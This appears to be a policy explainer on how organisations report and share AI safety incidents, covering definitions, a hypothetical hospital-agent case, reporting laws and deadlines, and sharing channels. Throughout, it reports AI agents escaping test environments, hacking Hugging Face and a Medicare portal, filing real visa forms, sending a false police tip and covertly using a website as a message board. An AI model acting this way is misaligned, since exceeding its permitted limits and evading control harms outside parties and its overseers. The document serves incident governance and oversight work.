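# Sharing Safety Incident Findings and Fixes Across Organisations and Legal Regimes

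## What organisations exchange after a safety incident

When organisations that build or use a technology share safety incidents, they tell one another what went wrong, why, and what they changed afterwards. Airlines, hospitals and computer-security teams have done this for decades. Companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) started later and have fewer established practices. Much of their attention now goes to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that browse the web, fill in forms or run code with little supervision.

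Organisations often face failures that others, under different laws, have already seen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, reports that Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but that OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union (EU). The EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. Other developers learned of the weakness because companies and outside researchers chose to publish.

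### A hypothetical case, and a real one like it

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an incident from its own testing. A model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them.

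The following hypothetical case has the same structure but higher stakes. Developer D, a company in California, supplies an administrative agent to Hospital G in Germany and Hospital C in California. Staff at G set the agent to fill in a practice form. The form does not load, and the agent sends one real patient's record to a health authority's live site. At C, the agent attempts the same thing, but a network filter stops the submission before it leaves the hospital. D then devises a fix that allows the agent to submit only to addresses approved for the task. G adds a rule that prohibits the agent from sending named patient data to any authority.

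### Incidents, findings, fixes and prohibitions

An incident is an event in which a system's behaviour or failure caused harm or broke a limit set for the system. What happened at G did both. The visa applications did no evident harm, but they also count as an incident because the model left a practice environment it had been instructed to stay in. A near miss, such as the blocked submission at C, is an event that could have become an incident, but something stopped it or it happened to do no harm.

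Definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as one kind of incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most policy definitions require actual harm, while several public databases also include events that nearly caused it. Statutes mostly define their own, narrower terms. Two organisations that report the same number of incidents may therefore have counted different kinds of events.

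US federal guidance of October 2026 uses a narrower category, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents now use for AI, and implies no particular level of capability. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator imposed. If an attacker hides text in a web page and the text tricks the agent into sending a patient's record, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The disclosure is still an incident in the wider sense above.

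A finding is a factual claim, drawn from incidents, about what failed, under which conditions and why. D's finding might be that when the agent can't reach the practice form but can reach the open web, it looks for a working form and submits to it. National law doesn't affect whether this is true, so if it is true of the agent in Germany, it is also true of the same agent with the same tools in California. The finding may still be wrong, or true of only one version of the model, but that is a question of evidence.

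A fix is a change meant to prevent a recurrence, such as a configuration, a filter, a test, a training change or a procedure. D's list of approved addresses resembles the strict network allowlists that the federal guidance recommends. It suits tasks whose destinations are known in advance. It would severely limit an agent that has to answer letters from new correspondents, and it would not stop an agent from sending the wrong record to an approved address. It also matters whether the fix is inside or outside the model. Wei and Heim point out that engineers can patch a security flaw, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. Retraining D's agent might make the stray submission rarer, while a working filter outside the model would block it every time the agent tries.

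A prohibition is a rule that forbids an act. Its force comes from a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy, and it binds only as far as that authority extends. G can forbid its agent to send named patient data to any authority. But Hospital C may well owe its own health authority reports that name patients, so an agent at C that obeyed G's rule could put the hospital in breach of the law. G's rule would not bind C however much incident data supported it, and G would still be bound by it after any number of harmless submissions. People who receive a finding, a fix and a prohibition in one document need to check the finding against evidence, test the fix on their own system, and establish who issued the prohibition and whom it binds.

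### Reporting, sharing and response

Organisations also confuse the channels. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It treats the three activities in its title as separate tools that people often refer to interchangeably. The table condenses its comparison and adds the hypothetical case.

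| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets set criteria, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | From a company to an authority | Depends on who can help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
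| In the hypothetical case | D tells its customers how the agent failed | G sends the notices that its law demands | G cuts off the agent and asks the authority to delete the record |

The Forum mostly uses "reporting" to mean what this section calls a mandatory report, a notification that a law requires, though the brief allows that companies may also report to authorities by choice. Some mandatory reports go to the people affected. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal information. Voluntary sharing is everything an organisation passes on without a legal duty to do so. The federal guidance of October also separates the two. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes a reporting stage in which organisations first meet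 their legal obligations and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to two federal centres.

One reason to keep reporting and sharing apart is that their purposes conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found few that pursue both learning and accountability, because companies hesitate to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The Forum concludes that members will share less if taking part in a sharing group exposes them to new reporting duties.

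Responding to an incident also delays reporting it, because people want to finish investigating before they tell anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have passed on preliminary findings sooner. In the hypothetical case, the health authority needs to know today that it holds a record it should not have, but it can wait for the explanation.

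The Forum and GovAI disagree on whether companies should be required to report near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels because it argues that broad mandates bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage early warnings. GovAI wants mandatory regimes to cover near misses, along with a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A wider mandate would bind the Forum's members, among others, which is a reason to read its advice with some care. But its concern about volume is legitimate, and Wei and Heim raise it too. They also report a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, which seems more important to get right than whether reporting is compulsory.

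### Three errors

The most obvious error is to leak private data, and people make it in good faith. D wants to show C exactly what happened at G, so it forwards the agent's log. The log contains the patient's record, because the agent was handling that record when it went wrong, so D's warning exposes the record again on a smaller scale. The details that make a log useful to an investigator, such as what users typed and what the agent did with it, are often private.

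A subtler error is to let the sender or an intermediary make decisions that only the recipient or its regulator may make. An intermediary is a body that receives reports from several organisations, protects and analyses them, and passes on findings. Suppose an intermediary circulates the near miss at C with the note "no report to authorities needed". The note may be correct under the law its author had in mind. But another hospital that files nothing because of the note has let an outsider decide its legal duties, and it is responsible if the note is wrong under the law that applies to it.

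The remaining error is to treat a local prohibition as universal. Wei and Heim mention a Chinese regulation of August 2023 that requires providers of generative AI services to report "illegal content" to the government. Chinese law determines what counts as illegal. A developer that used a list of such content as a filter for all its customers would be applying Chinese rules on speech to users in Brazil. This happens most easily when the list is shared without a record of its origin, because a blocked topic looks much like any other safety measure once nobody remembers why it was blocked.

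### Why organisations hold back

Liability is probably the strongest deterrent to sharing incident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes about founding the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. He had expected companies to contribute their own records, but after eight years they mostly have not. His explanation is that a lawsuit for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents it. Opponents in court may be able to get the record through discovery, in which each side obtains the other's documents. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction, in which a US jury found Meta and Google liable while about two thousand similar suits awaited the outcome. Hoefer adds that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which interests regulators and prosecutors as much as plaintiffs.

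Some evidence suggests that legal protection would encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded the reports from discovery, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than a record of actual reporting. Wei and Heim also warn that firms that fear litigation may write less down in the first place, which is worse than not sharing findings because even their own engineers then cannot learn from the event.

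Reputation can discourage disclosure in a similar way. Hoefer recounts another of Anthropic's disclosures, in which a model under test sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. The criticism was fair, but a company that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided criticism. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when a newspaper asked. Buie-Moltz (2026) interviewed Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Laseter fears that automatic punishment would push more firms to conceal incidents.

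Developers may also hesitate to share findings with competitors, because a full explanation of why an agent misbehaved may reveal how it was trained. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share such technical details, and they doubt that aviation's cooperative habits will carry over easily to such a competitive industry.

### What each gains from the others

Even so, organisations have reason to share, because no single one sees enough incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that developers and their customers hold detailed logs of their own systems' failures but know little about anyone else's. Severe failures are also rare in any one place. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to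 300 times as often as harmful events. These ratios come from medicine, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI, partly because the field has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues observe. If the ratios for AI are even roughly similar, most of the available lessons are in events like the one at C, which did no damage and which C has no pressing reason to mention.

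Organisations also learn where to look for problems from other people's reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, so a lack of automated alerts is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic says it discloses failures partly to prompt other developers to check for them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Frontier Model Forum says that a year of sharing among its members led to concrete safety improvements, though its brief gives no examples that an outsider could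 check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks incident sharing second in importance among its proposals and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

An organisation that shares its findings bears the burden while the others get the benefit, so each does best when the others share and it doesn't. Goodwill does not reliably overcome this, so companies need to get something in return. When US rail regulators set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, modelled on aviation's, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and Wei and Heim report that some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

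In the hypothetical case, staff at C see one blocked request among thousands in a filter's log, while staff at G see a data leak that could have been a fluke. Comparing the two would make it fairly clear that the agent does this repeatedly, in different hospitals, and that a network filter can stop it.

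## Establishing which reports the law requires

Before D, G and C compare what happened, each has to find out what it must tell the authorities, because some reporting deadlines expire within days, whereas voluntary sharing can wait. No single law covers AI incidents. A stray submission by an agent may fall under data-protection law, health law, securities law and a statute written for AI, or under none of them. Each law has its own definition, recipient and deadline.

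A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List every place and sector whose law could reach the event. Consider where the developer and the user of the system are established, where the affected people live, and where any outside computer that the agent touched is located. Hospitals, banks and listed companies have extra rules.
2. Test the facts against each law's own definition. Record the answer and the reason for it, above all when the answer is no.
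3. For each law that applies, note who receives the report, the deadline, and the moment from which the deadline runs.
4. Send those reports, and only then decide what to share voluntarily.

Reporting deadlines start at different events under different laws. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the period starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, and under California's AI law, it starts when a developer discovers the incident. Under the US securities rule, it starts only when a company determines that the incident is material to investors, so two companies with the same facts may disclose weeks apart. A response plan that lists only "72 hours" omits the event that starts the period.

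Some of these laws allow an incomplete first report. The GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases, and the EU AI Act allows a preliminary report on high-risk systems. An organisation under such rules does not need to finish its investigation before reporting. OpenAI waited until its investigation was over before it told the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

### Duties that apply with or without AI

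If personal data got out, the first deadline to expire will probably come from data-protection law. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf (a processor) must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the controller to notify them too. Fines for failing to meet these duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high, so organisations should check which version is in force.

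The breach notification rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives US hospitals at most 60 days from discovering a breach to tell patients. If the breach affects 500 people or more, they must also tell the federal health department within that period. They report smaller breaches to the department once a year. California gives its hospitals only 15 business days to tell both the patient and the state's Department of Public Health.

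Companies listed in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. As CNA explains, they must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. An AI agent that files a false form on a public website may not have caused a cybersecurity incident.

Breach laws require whoever is responsible for the data to send notices. When a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's system, the victim has to send them, even though the developer may be the only one who knows what happened. Fischer and Presta also note that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data, in which case these laws usually require nothing.

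### The AI statutes

Laws written for AI mostly set a higher threshold. The table shows these laws as they stood in December 2026. A dash marks a term that a developer has to look up in the statute. Anyone facing a deadline should read the current text anyway, because legislators have changed several of these laws in the past year or so.

| Law and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
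|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55. Applies now; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets and confidential information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
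| EU AI Act, Article 73. No practical effect before 2 December 2027 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | As for Article 55 | National law decides |
| California, SB 53. In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
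| New York, RAISE Act. From January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | — | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315. From January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | — | — | — |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures. In force since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or higher | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and the police | — | Heavier punishment if a late or false report leads to major harm |

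California's definition covers four kinds of event. The first two are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, each of which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute uses only for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

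Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this bar. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline but keep nearly the same definition, so their laws will probably produce few additional reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of its law to have consequences well beyond the state. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November the state recommended new legislation on safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while Connecticut has concentrated on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

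The EU's definition is wider, but lawyers disagree about what it covers. A serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hack with none of these results arguably falls outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta point out that these guidelines are not binding.

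The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is clearer for the companies that have signed it. They should send a first report within 2 days of learning that a model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They should then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing is voluntary, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The Commission published a standard reporting template in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

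Article 73 could matter more to hospitals, because it covers high-risk systems of any size. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the Commission's guidelines on it to take effect in August 2026. That date no longer holds, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed the high-risk duties. A National Law Review article on the law's entry into force gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, mainly AI built into regulated products.

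Article 73 has no practical effect yet, because the rules that the Commission's draft Omnibus postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk. One could still argue that it already applies legally, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The delay gives the Commission time to address the objections of Fernández Ashman and colleagues, who found that the draft guidelines assume one system causes one event and give users, researchers and whistleblowers no channel for their own reports.

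China's measures apply to network operators in general. They list software faults among the causes of an incident, so an agent's failure can qualify if its consequences are large enough. An incident is "relatively major" if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people. A company has four hours to report, so it needs someone on duty at night who has the authority to file.

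### The federal practices of October 2026

US organisations have voluntary guidance for the many incidents that no statute covers. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate AI agents. It wrote them with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices are mainly for developers, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

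The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They distinguish both from a cybersecurity incident. The National Law Review explains that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. But an agent can also make a payment, write to an outsider or move machinery without permission. None of these requires a hack, so a company that looks only at its security alerts may never see them.

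Under the reporting practices, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They should also give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts. Voluntary reports go to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The agencies also want organisations to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

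All this depends on records that organisations may not keep by default. Under the practices, organisations should keep tamper-resistant logs and preserve model weights, test environments and rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them. Rejected actions matter especially for near misses, because a blocked request may be the only trace of what the agent tried to do.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the NIST document neglects the organisations affected by incidents. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article's writer helps run a security company that could sell services to such victims, but the objection is fair, because the practices cover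 what developers should send to victims and give victims little help in preparing for it.

The guidance is not legally binding, but the National Law Review expects it to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, which would give it some force in court.

NIST's broader guidance is at an earlier stage. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, perhaps with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but has set no deadlines. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants wanted common reporting formats and stronger contract terms on when vendors must notify their customers. Hospitals can put such terms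 in their vendor contracts without waiting for NIST.

### What the White House has asked for

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Within days the task force declared that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and said this was a national security duty and not voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking compliance and no sanction. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

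*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had since adopted a charter. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. Its recommendations are due by February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force's leaders differ in how much compulsion they favour. Clayton has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, wants the government to be able to verify companies' claims itself. Michael sounds warier of new law. In Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he promised to publish within a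 week or two the rules that already apply to AI developers, and warned that Congress might otherwise write a law that kills the industry. The rules do not seem to have appeared by early December.

In November the task force proposed some relief from liability, but press accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, presents a 12-month limit on liability as an incentive for AI companies to report incidents. The administration's statement, as quoted in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, refers to providers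 of critical infrastructure, which fits Geller's version better, so an AI developer would be unwise to count on protection yet.

In the most recent step, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Several bipartisan bills before Congress would require incident reporting, but Tam notes that none has become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states may still move faster.

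### Who heard what, and when

A warning can be delayed before the developer notices the event, before it tells the victim, and before it tells an authority. Statutory deadlines mostly apply to the last of these delays, and they start only after the developer has noticed the event. A developer can therefore meet every deadline and still warn people months late.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely cause. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The breach was already public when OpenAI discovered its likely role,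 so for OpenAI this must mean before it announced that role.

Californian officials judged that the event fell below their reporting threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. In October the EU's AI Office judged the companies' accounts insufficient and sent them requests for information. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but it is one only in a loose sense. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. In Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a spokesperson says the Commission has sent only requests and is assessing the replies. The same article cites Bloomberg's sources, who expect formal proceedings in December or January.

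It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that view, the July notices were voluntary.

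In a related case, OpenAI's agents used a German programmers' website as a message board from 11 May to 2 July, and independent researchers exposed this in early September. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman did not say when it had arrived, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

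OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the agent breached the Medicare portal, by TechRadar's count. It apparently did not notice the breach for nearly eight weeks, then spent about a month investigating. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have cut most of that month but would not have shortened the time before discovery. Because the victim was a government body, one email notified both the victim and the authority.

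The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October show the same pattern. The false homicide tip went to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and TechRadar reports that nobody detected it for 72 days. The police learned of the problem within about two weeks of its detection. A State Department official said that Anthropic had informed the department of one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News. The earliest was about five months old when the public learned of it. Anthropic's published report did not name the systems involved. Neither episode caused death or injury, so it is hard to see how SB 53 could have required a report.

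Better detection would have helped more in these cases than shorter deadlines. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three earlier breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. None of the reporting deadlines above would have made Anthropic do that review.

### Whether to widen the duties

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its brief proposes extending those laws to near misses. It would also extend them to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the EU's uncertainty about tests. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, which would help victims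 find out whose agent they were dealing with. Developers would have to plan their repairs, and someone would check that they had made them.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says such inquiries have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Independent investigation seems the strongest of GovAI's proposals, because a company that volunteers for an investigation can also decide what the investigators may see.

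The case against wider reporting duties is strongest for near misses, because there are so many of them. C's filter blocks thousands of requests, and many of those could count as posing a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident. Requiring reports may also make them less candid, since a company that fears the legal exposure Hoefer describes can still word its reports to protect itself in a lawsuit. Investigators would also need access to logs and models that contain trade secrets and private data.

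A narrower rule might get most of the benefit by requiring a report whenever an agent acts without permission on a system outside its operator's control, even if no one is harmed. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the visa forms and the police tip. It would leave the blocked request at C to voluntary channels.

### The notices that D, G and C owe

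Suppose staff at G notice the stray submission at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday. G is the controller because it decides how to use its patients' data. Sending a record to a health authority that had no reason to receive it is an unauthorised disclosure. Because the record contains health data, G can hardly claim that a risk to the patient is unlikely. G should notify its data protection authority by 9 a.m. on Friday, even if nobody yet knows why the agent sent the record.

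The authority to notify depends on who runs the hospital, and some church hospitals in Germany answer to the church's own data protection supervisor. It is not the health authority that received the record, so G's request to delete the record doesn't count as the notice. If the health authority deletes it promptly, G can reasonably argue that the risk is not high and that it need not notify the patient, though it may well do so anyway. EU cybersecurity law also requires hospitals to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, but one misdirected record probably doesn't qualify.

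D handles the data on G's behalf and must tell G without undue delay once it learns of the breach. If D notices first, G's 72 hours will normally start when G receives D's message. D does not have to report the incident to California under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured. D may also not be a frontier developer if it built its agent on another company's model.

Article 55 concerns D only if D itself provides one of the most powerful general-purpose models. In that case, it is harder to decide whether the incident counts as serious, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the definition of a serious incident includes infringements of obligations that protect such rights. A single record may well not be enough to meet that definition, but D should get written advice on this within the 15 days that the Code of Practice would allow. Article 73 does not yet apply,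 and an agent that fills in administrative forms may never count as high-risk.

At C, no data left the hospital. If the agent had permission to use the record for its task, C does not have to send a breach notice. If the agent had no reason to open the record, the access itself may count as a breach. C needs to find out quickly which of these happened, because California's deadline for notice is 15 business days from detection.

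| Who | Notice | Recipient | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Breach of data it handles for G | G | Without undue delay after D learns of it |
| G | Personal data breach | Its data protection authority | Friday, 9 a.m. |
| G | Notice of the breach, if the risk is high | The patient | Without undue delay |
| C | Only if the agent had no permission to open the record | The patient and the state health department | 15 business days after detection |
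| C | The same event under federal rules, if it counts as a breach | The patient; the federal health department | 60 days after discovery; for a single patient, the department's yearly deadline |
| D and C | Voluntary: a control incident at G, a near miss at C | The NIST and NSA centres | None |

C should record why it decided that it owed no notice, the date, and the name of whoever decided. If the health department later asks about the blocked request, C will need to show that it considered the question at the time.

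## Choosing whom to share with

Once D, G and C have sent the legally required notices, they can decide who else to tell about the incident. They can write directly to an affected party, tell a closed industry group, report to an independent intermediary, report to a government body, or publish. Most organisations will need to use more than one of these routes and share different information through each. For example, the health authority needs to know which record to delete, while a hospital in another country needs to know how the agent failed but not the patient's name.

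### Telling the affected party directly

Direct notice is the fastest route because D knows who its customers are and can warn all of them on the day it learns of the failure. The message takes little work to send, and only the recipients see it. The main drawback is that D has admitted a fault in writing to people who might cancel their contracts or sue.

This route leaves out everyone the sender doesn't know about. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes researchers who report a flaw to one AI developer and overlook the other firms it affects. G would make the same mistake if it complained only to D. If D built its agent on another company's model and that model causes the failure, other products that use it may fail in the same way. So D should also write to the model's developer, who can warn its other customers without telling D who they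 are.

People outside the industry may not know whom to contact. Wei and Heim found that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what happened. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a tool that asks a few questions and routes the report to the right recipients. It accepts flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents, so a nurse who sees an agent misbehave doesn't have to classify the problem before reporting it. The initiative also compared twelve reporting systems and found that their rules on anonymity and disclosure vary widely, so anyone with confidential material should read the rules before sending it.

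### Closed industry groups

A closed group lets competitors exchange details that they would not publish. The main one for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose member firms all signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from.
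- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who is behind an attack, how it works and which technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum deliberately limited the agreement's scope to major risks to national security and public safety. Its staff spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define that scope and set up legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had already arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

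The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It plans a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and may open further channels to governments.

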